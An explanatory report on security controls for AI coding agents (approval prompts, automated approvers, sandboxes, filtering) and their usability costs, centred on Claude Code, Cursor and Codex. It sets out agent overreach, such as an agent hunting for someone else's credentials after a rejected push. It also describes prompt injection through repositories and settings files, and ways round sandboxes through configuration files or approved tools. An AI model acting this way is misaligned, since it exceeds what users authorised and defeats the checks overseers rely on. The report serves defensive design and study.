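# Security controls and usability in AI agents: approval steps, sandboxes and input filtering against speed and flexibility

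## What agents do, how they are restrained and what it costs

An AI agent is a system built on a large language model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, such as a shell for running commands, a browser or an email account. Each time the agent asks to do something outside the model, it makes a tool call. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, defines such a system by a loop in which the agent receives a goal from a person, splits it into smaller tasks, acts through its tools, observes the results and revises its plan until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The definition adds that people check on the agent far less often than it acts.

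An agent that stopped for a person's approval at every step would save that person little work, but if it never stopped, one wrong inference could lead it to delete a folder or leak a password before anyone noticed. The controls that companies and researchers put on agents fall between these extremes, and each gives up some speed or flexibility.

### One task and five controls

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the fix needs a package of ready-made code from a public registry. The agent reads the bug report and the project's files, then edits the code. It runs an install command, which downloads the package and may also execute a script that came with it. It then runs the tests and pushes the code, uploading the new version to the repository the developer shares with colleagues. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution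 Risk* warns that coding agents run such commands with the same permissions as the user. The agent could therefore delete or upload anything the developer could.

An input filter inspects the bug report before it reaches the model and removes or flags passages that look like instructions to the agent. It can also remove text the agent needs, since a report about a command-line program may consist largely of commands.

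An approval prompt appears just before a tool call runs. It shows the developer the install command, and later the push, and waits for a yes or no. NVIDIA describes manual approval as the most common way to manage the risk, but also as a source of friction, because developers must keep returning to the application. They may then start approving without reviewing, which is known as approval fatigue. An allowlist of actions or destinations that need no approval reduces the number of prompts.

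Automated approval acts at the same moment, but a second model decides instead of the developer, so nobody has to come back to the window. The second model takes time to run and can wrongly approve or block an action.

A sandbox enforces limits on the files, programs and network addresses that an agent can reach while a command runs. It matters most at the install step, because a human or model approving the install command may not see what the package's script then does. NVIDIA says that an application can inspect a tool call before it starts but cannot monitor it once another process takes over, and that attackers exploit this by using an approved tool to reach a restricted one. A boundary enforced by the operating system covers every process inside it.

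NVIDIA's AI red team, a group that looks for weaknesses by attacking systems, regards three limits as mandatory:

- no network connections except to known-good locations
- no writing to files outside the project's folder
- no writing to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are, because programs named in them often run outside the sandbox.

The restrictions start to interfere with the work as soon as the agent tries to install the package. Unless someone has put the registry on the allowlist, the download fails or a prompt appears. The same applies to the push.

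Information-flow control tracks data through the whole task. It labels each piece by origin and secrecy, marking a stranger's bug report as untrusted, for example, and a password file as secret. The labels determine which actions the agent may take. If the address for a push came from the bug report, the system refuses the push, however innocent the wording. But sometimes the agent should act on untrusted text, such as a bug report that correctly names the package version to install.

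NVIDIA recommends combining these controls in tiers. The first is a company-wide list of forbidden files, which no approval can override. The agent can read and write freely inside the project folder, except for configuration files, and a short allowlist permits specific exceptions. Everything else is refused unless the user approves the individual case, so the approval prompt is a fallback for cases nobody foresaw.

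### Where the harm comes from

One possible cause of harm is an attacker who uses prompt injection, hiding instructions in content that the agent will read so that it serves the attacker instead of its user. For a coding agent, that content includes repositories, proposed code changes and the instruction files that agents consult. Syed and colleagues attribute the problem to the models, which do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. They cite a benchmark by Zhan and colleagues with 1,054 test cases and 30 agents, in which attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded about one time in four. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result shows that the weakness was real but is weak evidence of the success rate today.

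Overreach is when an agent decides by itself, without an attacker's influence, to go beyond what the user asked for or authorised. In the bug-fixing task, if the repository rejected the push, the agent might search the machine for another person's credentials and use them to try again.

Agents also make honest mistakes, in which they try to do what the user asked and get it wrong. Syed and colleagues give the examples of an agent that deletes active files because their names match the word "old", and a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to an outside service. They offer these as illustrations, not as recorded incidents.

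The user is the remaining source of risk. A careless user may approve a command without reading it or give the agent a password it does not need, and a malicious one may ask the agent to copy an employer's code to a private account.

| Control | Prompt injection | Overreach | Honest mistakes | Careless or malicious user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | Yes, if it recognises the instruction | No | No | Hardly, since the request comes from the user |
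| Approval prompt | Yes, if the user reads and understands it | Same condition | Same condition | No, since this user gives the approval |
| Automated approval | Yes, if the danger shows in the action | Same condition | Same condition | Partly, if the user cannot overrule it |
| Sandbox | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Only if the user cannot move the boundary |
| Information-flow control | Yes, for the flows its rules cover | Partly | Partly, mainly leaks | Only if the user cannot change the labels |

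A filter only detects hostile text, so it can't help when there is none, which is why the first row is so short. A sandbox works whatever the cause of an action, but it only blocks actions that cross its boundary. It won't stop an agent from pushing a bad fix to a permitted repository. NVIDIA leaves inaccurate output out of its guidance and treats it as the user's responsibility. Good results against prompt injection are therefore weak evidence of how well the same product prevents overreach or mistakes.

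### Measures of protection and of cost

Two rates measure protection. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions or texts that a control lets through. The two can differ a good deal because a filter may miss a malicious instruction that the model then does not follow. This counts as a false negative but not as a successful attack.

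One measure of a control's burden is the false positive rate, the share of harmless actions or texts that it blocks. The task completion rate, which papers often call utility, is the share of test tasks that the agent finishes. The number of prompts per session measures how often the user is interrupted. Time includes both the computing delay that a control adds and the minutes an agent sits idle because its user is away. Setup work includes writing allowlists, labels and policies and keeping them current, which task completion benchmarks don't measure.

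A protection figure means little by itself. In an invented example, an agent faces 100 test tasks of ten harmless actions each, and 20 attacks that each depend on one dangerous action. With no control, the agent finishes 90 tasks and all 20 attacks succeed. A control that blocks every action achieves a perfect 0% for both attack success rate and false negative rate, but the agent finishes none of the tasks.

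A selective control might block 18 of the 20 dangerous actions and 20 of the 1,000 harmless ones. Its attack success rate is 10%, so it protects less well than the control that blocks everything. Its false positive rate is 2%. If false blocks fall at random and each one ends a task, about 82% of 10-action tasks (0.98¹⁰) avoid them, and completions drop from 90 to about 74. The share that avoids them shrinks the longer an agent works alone, and for tasks of 100 actions it is about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰).

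The designer could instead send each blocked action to the user for approval, so that no task has to fail. A task of 100 actions would then produce about two needless prompts. The prompts would also be nearly useless as warnings, because attacks are rare in ordinary use. If there were one dangerous action for every 10,000 harmless ones, this control would raise more than 200 false alarms for each real one.

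The measures also differ in how far they can be trusted. A completion rate comes from running the tasks and counting how many the agent finishes. Protection is harder to establish. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, which can be proved only by showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. An attack success rate of 0% therefore covers only the attacks that the testers tried. The paper also lists "unauthorized denial of use" as one of three kinds of security violation, alongside the unauthorised release and modification of information. Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind an intruder who crashes the system, but a control that blocks everything also prevents legitimate users from using it.

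### Why people work around controls

Several of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles reappear in agent security. Least privilege means giving every program and user only the rights needed for the job, which is the reasoning behind a sandbox. Fail-safe defaults mean refusing access unless a rule permits it, as an allowlist does. Psychological acceptability, the principle that concerns usability, means making the interface easy enough that "users routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". The mechanism should also match the user's idea of what needs protecting, because a user who has to translate that idea into a very different language of rules will make errors.

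The principle predicts errors, but not that people will deliberately avoid a control they understand. The usual source on deliberate avoidance is *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008), which draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security policies. Their decisions depended on the costs and benefits they expected for themselves and those they perceived for the organisation. The paper concludes that managers should treat willingness to comply like a financial budget, because it can limit what any security measure achieves.

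*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a slide presentation that draws on the same work, adds that perceived cost matters more than measurable cost and that the load adds up across tasks. The costs it lists include mental effort, delay and having to restart the main task. An approval prompt has much the same effects on someone who has turned to other work. Seventeen interviews are few, but *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also found that a perceived conflict between security and productive work was among the reasons for not complying.

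If these works are right, people will work around controls that burden them without a benefit they can see. Browser warnings provide a large test of this prediction. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to 25.4 million warnings, using the usage reports that Chrome and Firefox send to their makers. Some warnings were about sites on a list of known malware or phishing pages. Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser could not verify a site's identity.

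| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (identity not verified) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six types of warning, which contradicts the view that people always ignore them. The pattern still fits the prediction fairly well. The list of dangerous sites was almost never wrong, whereas a harmless but badly configured server could set off an SSL warning. Chrome users also clicked fastest through the error they saw most often. They clicked through about half of those warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates, and Akhawe and Felt interpreted this as a sign of fatigue.

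False alarms cannot be the whole explanation, since Firefox users faced them too and continued past only a third of the warnings. Akhawe and Felt could not isolate the cause. The browsers' warnings looked different, and the Firefox figure comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings, all shown to users of pre-release versions. Chrome did not let users bypass warnings on some important sites, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

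Another possible explanation, which bears directly on agents, is how often the browsers asked. Firefox by default remembered an exception once the user had made it, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Strict security doctrine favours asking again. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a check on every access and distrusted remembered answers, and NVIDIA rejects reusing one approval for actions that break the sandbox's isolation. Yet people dismissed most of Chrome's SSL warnings, but not most of Firefox's. Extra clicks did not obviously help, since 84% of the Firefox users who took the first two steps past the warning also took the third.

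App permissions did worse than most browser warnings. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the screen that then listed every phone resource an app could use before the user installed it. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. In a survey of 308 people and a laboratory study of 25, only 17% paid attention to the list during a given installation, and 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time when permissions had made them cancel. Felt and colleagues did not study motivation, so their results support the part of the prediction about benefits that people do not see, but provide less evidence about costs.

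Neither study describes a fixed limit. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) reports that better warning design had since led a larger share of people to heed browser warnings, although many still did not understand them.

Technical skill may not make users much more likely to heed security warnings. Akhawe and Felt found that 34.8% of Linux users clicked through Firefox's phishing warning, compared with 8.9% of Windows users. Users of pre-release browsers also ignored several kinds of warning more often. However, Linux users clicked through Chrome's malware warning less often than Windows users did, and Akhawe and Felt only assumed that Linux and pre-release users were more skilled. If that assumption is right, these groups are probably the closest match in the older data to the developers who now answer a coding agent's approval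 prompts.

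## Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic. It runs on a developer's computer, where it can read and edit files and run shell commands. Until August 2026, its default was to ask the user before acting. Anthropic has published figures on how users answered, but outsiders cannot check most of them, and Anthropic released the most striking ones when it replaced the prompts as the default.

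### The original design

Claude Code launched with what Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls "the simplest possible defense". The agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write a file, run a shell command or use the network. Reading files can't by itself delete or leak anything, but it can expose the agent to an attacker's hidden instructions. The design doesn't block those instructions and relies on the user to notice when the agent tries to act on them.

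In the bug-fixing task, the agent can read the report and the code without a prompt, but it needs approval for the edit, the install, the test run and the push. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this default prevents users from starting a large task and leaving it to run unattended.

A prompt like this protects only users who can tell a harmful command from a harmless one. Anthropic thought it could assume this of developers because they can read shell commands, know that `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it, and already install packages from untrusted sources several times a week. That last habit might also make them less cautious. Anthropic did not make the same assumption for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, because its typical user is much less likely to understand such commands.

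Even users who can read a command can't always judge whether it is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. It found that automatic or poorly informed approvals contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in its sample. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares approval designs, found that most prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format. Previews that mark each changed line give the user more information, but products show them for file edits, not commands.

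The prompt also has to appear before untrusted code can run. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, an attacker added a settings file to a repository with an instruction to run a program at startup. Claude Code read that file before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so starting Claude Code there ran the attacker's program. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such files.

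Approval fatigue appeared within weeks, according to Anthropic. The company's first response was a sandbox, which cut the number of prompts by 84%.

### How users answer the prompts

In early 2026 Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic argued that such a high approval rate suggests many users click through by reflex. The August article announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, which automates approvals.

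The approval rate alone doesn't establish that. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a perfectly attentive user would approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. If users should refuse every irreversible action and nothing else, the correct approval rate would be about 99%, which is higher than the actual rate. The 0.8% is only a rough guide to Claude Code, because it covers many kinds of agent and a model classified the actions.

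Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* gives a stricter estimate from Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology. An engineer there built his own automated approver, which passed 90% of actions as routine and sent anything sensitive to a person. By his standard, about one action in ten needed human review, though not necessarily refusal.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. The models may have improved, or new users may have brought simpler tasks. Allow rules written by users should, if anything, have lowered the rate, because they remove routine requests from the count and leave a larger share of questionable ones.

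Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of commands. The difference suggests that people read plans more closely than commands. However, many of the rejections may have had nothing to do with danger, since users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. It recommends that tools let users distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue.

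Users' settings are better evidence that many of them don't want approval prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by hand that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, such as Python or Node, to run anything. Allowing an interpreter is hardly narrower than allowing any command, because a Python script can delete files or start other programs. About 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

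People choose to write a rule or change a mode, so these figures don't depend on guessing what a click meant. They fit the compliance budget that Beautement and colleagues described. The figures don't show how much of this behaviour was reckless, because some of the sessions may have run in isolated environments, where the agent could do little damage. Anthropic advises people to skip permission checks only in such environments.

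### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic also reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. The finding is based on interactive Claude Code sessions of people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

| | New users | Experienced users |
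|---|---|---|
| Sessions with all actions approved automatically | about 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but instead of approving each step, they let it work and step in when something goes wrong.

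The figures can also be read less favourably. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stressed that experienced users do not intervene much more often, and they left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The reasons for interrupting were also mostly unrelated to danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steer new users towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

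Interrupting is also limited as a safeguard because it comes after the action has begun. It can save an afternoon's work when the agent has misunderstood a task, but no one can react quickly enough to stop a folder from being deleted. In its later article on containment, Anthropic accepts that this style of supervision requires users who are technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off track, and that it suits multi-agent systems even less.

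### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Users may approve a request because they are inattentive or because it is harmless. An approval rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, but an experiment can, because the experimenter knows which request is dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment rather than on their own projects. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

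The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated approver blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reported that the approver blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

| | Automated approver blocked | Automated approver allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
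| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the automated approver would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%. Adding the testers to the automated approver would therefore stop six more commands, but all 1,053 people would have to keep answering prompts for whole sessions.

That calculation assumes that a refusal by either the user or the automated approver is final, and that users pay as much attention with an automated approver behind them as they do alone, though they might well pay less. It also assumes that users still see every prompt. If they saw only the commands that the automated approver had blocked, and could overrule it, they would never see the six it had missed. If they overruled it as often as the testers approved those commands, only 137 would stay blocked. That figure is pessimistic, because a warning from the automated approver would probably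 make users more careful, but the result still depends heavily on whether users can overrule the approver.

The testers and the automated approver also tended to miss the same commands. If their errors had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the automated approver allowed, but they caught 6. Some of the commands were probably harder for anyone to recognise, and a second reviewer adds less protection against those than its overall catch rate suggests.

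Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated approver's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people at different stages. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to make the swap. If people who clicked quickly reached 50 prompts more often than careful readers, that could explain part of the decline. Fatigue is still the more natural explanation, and Akhawe and Felt drew the same conclusion about Chrome's most common SSL warning.

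With more than a thousand testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points either way. It is much less certain that the figure applies to ordinary users. The testers weren't protecting their own code, and a person paid to finish a session in a throwaway environment has little reason to study each command. Developers at work have more to lose and may refuse more commands. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent that oversteps in real work may propose something that looks reasonable.

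The experiment also lacks a false positive rate for either side, which makes the 89% and the 13.6% hard to judge. Claude Code users in general refuse 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, some of them did notice the danger early on, when they refused about 17% of dangerous commands. By the end of long sessions they refused 5%, which would mean they barely distinguished dangerous commands from ordinary ones. This comparison is only suggestive because it combines two different groups of people.

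Anthropic designed the study, paid for it and published the results in the article justifying its new default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the main conclusion, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also noted that the automated approver let 11% of the commands through and asked for independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt injection.

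Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have worked on different tasks. The rates also cover only flagged sessions, so if the monitoring raised more false alarms in auto mode, that mode's rate would be lower even if both modes were equally safe.

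### Evidence from outside the company

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 79% of whom used Claude Code, in August and September 2026. They asked about inattention directly instead of inferring it from approvals. Of the developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest, at 36%, for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, through which data can leave a computer.

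Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful with approval prompts. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't review the remaining prompts more closely and, if anything, approved more without close review. These results undermine the assumption behind Claude Code's original design, since people with the skill and habit of checking code often didn't apply them to the prompts.

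The survey relies on self-reports, and its volunteer respondents don't represent developers in general. Recruitment through social media also attracted many careless or duplicate answers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions. But they weren't defending a product of their own, and their results match Anthropic's on the main point. The results of Yan's experiment with 113 people, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, also match on this point. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the simulated agent overreached.

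People who answer many prompts will therefore probably let through a large share of dangerous commands. How large that share is among developers working on their own code remains unknown. The conclusion applies to typical reviewers, not the most careful ones. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and that it can't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The August article again recommends reviewing changes to such infrastructure in person. That advice makes sense only if people pay much more attention to a few important requests than the testers paid to many routine ones.

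### The case for keeping people in the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents need human supervision while they run. Developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. Testing long sequences is also too expensive for most organisations that use agents. Some errors will therefore surface only in use, and a few of those will be harmful or irreversible.

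The paper accepts that current oversight works badly. It draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an industrial machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. The paper argues that approving an agent's actions has the same effect, because people lose their attention and their grasp of the work. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train future models on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will reward confident summaries over plans that invite scrutiny.

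Several proposed fixes give people fewer and better decisions to make. With plan review, the user approves the whole plan once instead of each step, and Anthropic's 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. But the agent makes its plan before it has read everything it will encounter. A plan to "update the package and push the fix" does not mention the script inside the package or the stranger's credentials that the agent may find when the push fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do, but that trust is misplaced unless the software restricts the agent to its plan.

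In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all the changes together. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives this approach some support. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of changed code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. However, careful developers may both inspect comparisons and review actions closely, so the comparisons may not be the cause. Batch review suits only changes that the user can undo, because the agent has already made them by the time the user sees them.

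Other proposals aim to keep the reviewer alert. An organisation can plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, as Anthropic's experiment did once with each tester. A reviewer who misses one could take a break, hand over to a colleague or go back for training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees. Once the results matter, reviewers may also learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

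Rotation, shifts and enforced breaks limit how long each person reviews at a stretch. As a rough estimate from the tester experiment, keeping every reviewer as alert as the testers were early in a session would raise the catch rate from 13.6% to about 17%. About five in six dangerous commands would still get through.

Another problem is that the person who approves a coding agent's actions is usually the one who wants the task finished, and each refusal delays it. Mitchell and colleagues propose separating the roles, so that the reviewer is someone who does not benefit from the approval. Nuro's in-house approver could have worked this way, since it posted sensitive actions to the company's chat system for a person to review. A separate reviewer takes up a second person's time and adds a wait for the answer, and a developer working alone has nobody to ask.

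One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, so designers shouldn't build around a temporary weakness. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise one step of a plan already under way, which is much harder. Anthropic's data on experienced users could support either side, depending on whether their interruptions count as supervision. The proposed fixes come mainly from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues do not test them on coding agents. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance, so a company that builds such a system may lose customers to one that doesn't.

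### What outside bodies expect of human oversight

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also watch for anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The article covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, so it doesn't apply to every coding agent. An approval prompt lets the user refuse an action, but it does little against automation bias, and answering dozens of prompts may well make the bias worse. Mitchell and colleagues criticise rules of this kind for barely addressing whether overseers can realistically meet them at each decision.

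Guidance written for agents is more selective about which actions need approval. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* calls on organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, and names four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Under such a scheme, a push to a shared repository or a deletion in a live database would need approval, while an edit to a local file would not. Claude Code originally required approval for all three. Draft guidance on securing agents from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency also treats overloading human reviewers as a separate risk. An attacker could exploit it by having an agent make a long run of harmless requests before the dangerous one.

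Anthropic has argued against requiring people to approve every action, saying this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It has a commercial interest in that position, but neither Article 14 nor the Singapore framework demands approval of every action. Both leave organisations to decide how to make oversight work, and it is difficult to verify whether it does. An inspector can see that a product has a stop button, but someone has to test the people in charge, for example with planted errors, to find out whether they would notice a dangerous action in time.

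## Sandboxes in Claude Code, Cursor and Claude Cowork

A sandbox reduces the need for approval prompts by limiting the harm a command can do. If the operating system stops a command from deleting files outside the project or contacting an unknown server, the user has less reason to inspect it first. Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, both introduced sandboxes because users had stopped reading the prompts.

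### How the operating system confines a command

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox would handle the install command in the bug-fixing task like this:

1. Claude Code works out the limits from the user's settings. By default, a command can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and the list of sites it can contact is empty.
2. Claude Code starts the command under a restriction mechanism of the operating system, Seatbelt on a Mac or bubblewrap on Linux.
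3. The install command starts the package's script, which may start other programs. They all inherit the same limits.
4. If any of them tries to write outside the permitted folders, the operating system refuses and the program gets an error.
5. None of them has a direct route to the internet. They can reach only a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of the requested site against the allowlist, and an unlisted site normally triggers a prompt.

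Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the sandbox needs limits on both files and the network. With only file limits, an agent under an attacker's control could read the user's login keys and send them out over the network. With only network limits, it could reach the internet by altering a program or startup file that later runs outside the sandbox.

The default file limits mostly restrict writing. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. OpenAI made the same choice for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings outside the project, so restricting reads to the project would break many ordinary tasks. Both products therefore rely mainly on the network limit to keep files with passwords and keys secret.

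Some files inside the project also need protection. If a command could edit Claude Code's settings there, it could give itself more permissions or add a program that Claude Code would start outside the sandbox. Claude Code blocks writes to these files even if the user has allowed writes to the folder that contains them, and Codex makes its equivalent files read-only. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent could still alter a package stored in the project, and the user's editor could later run that package with full permissions.

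### What the 84% and 40% figures count

Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reported that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures aren't directly comparable because one measures permission prompts and the other measures how often agents stop.

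Anthropic counted prompts, while Cursor counted stops, which Haugland does not define further. The two measures can change by very different amounts. If an agent produces 25 prompts in every session without a sandbox and 4 with one, the sandbox cuts prompts by 84%, but every session is still interrupted.

The starting points also differed, because Claude Code originally asked about most operations while Cursor let users approve commands automatically. If Cursor's unsandboxed group included users who did this, the sandbox had fewer stops to remove. Anthropic's figure comes from its own staff, who know the product unusually well. Cursor's figure probably reflects a broader group, since about a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox. But Haugland does not say that users were assigned to the sandbox at random, so those who kept it on may have had work that suited it.

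If other users saw the same 84% reduction, a session with 50 prompts would have 8 instead. That might keep users more alert, but Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. The larger benefit is probably that the sandbox limits the damage from commands that now run without a prompt, and this protection doesn't depend on anyone reading them. Neither company reported how many attacks its sandbox stopped.

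Cursor compared agents with and without the sandbox on an internal benchmark. The sandboxed agents often retried a blocked command without asking for wider access. Cursor then changed the error messages to name the restriction and, in some cases, to recommend asking for more permissions. Haugland reports that results improved significantly but gives no scores, so it is unclear how many fewer tasks, if any, the sandboxed agents still complete.

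### How Codex combines a sandbox with approvals

Codex has separate settings for what a command can reach and when the agent must ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the common combinations:

| Sandbox | Approval setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | On request | Reads files; asks before editing, running commands or using the network |
| Read-only | Never | Only reads files and never asks |
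| Project folder writable | On request | Edits and runs commands in the project; asks before editing elsewhere or using the network |
| Project folder writable | Untrusted commands only | Edits freely; asks before running any command not known to be safe |
| None | Never | No boundary and no prompts; OpenAI advises against it |

The settings are separate, so a user can turn off the prompts and keep the boundary. Actions that need wider access then fail, and the agent does what it can without them.

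For projects under version control, OpenAI recommends a writable project folder with approvals on request. In the bug-fixing task, the agent could then edit the code and run the tests without asking, but it would need approval for the install, the push, and recording the change in the project's history, which Codex makes read-only. A second model can answer these requests in the user's place, but it reviews only actions that already need approval.

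The cloud version of Codex avoids some of these requests by splitting the work into two phases. A setup phase with network access installs the packages the user specified. The system then removes any passwords or keys it used, and the agent works offline by default. This suits projects where the user knows in advance which packages are needed, but an offline agent can't download another package if it discovers halfway through that the fix needs one.

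OpenAI (2026) reports that the company also makes exceptions to the sandbox it requires for its own staff. Common harmless commands, such as those that view proposed code changes, can run outside it without approval. The company permits a managed list of expected sites and asks for approval of unfamiliar ones.

### What breaks, and how users widen the boundary

Each new site or folder the agent needs requires a setting or an approval. Some tools don't work in the sandbox even after the user has allowed the site they need. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice for Claude Code is often to relax the sandbox.

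| Task | Why it fails | Suggested remedy | What the remedy opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download from a new registry | The site is not on the allowlist | Allow the site | Whatever that site offers |
| Run Docker, which packages software in containers | It is incompatible with the sandbox | Run chosen Docker commands outside | Everything those commands can do with the user's full access |
| Query a database | Most database drivers ignore the proxy | Run the script outside | The user's full access, through a script the agent may be able to edit |
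| Push code over SSH, an encrypted login protocol, on a Mac | The connection can't authenticate to the proxy | Switch to HTTPS, or run git's network commands outside | With the second option, any site git can reach |
| Test against a server on the same Mac | The sandbox blocks direct local connections | Allow local connections | Every service listening on that computer |

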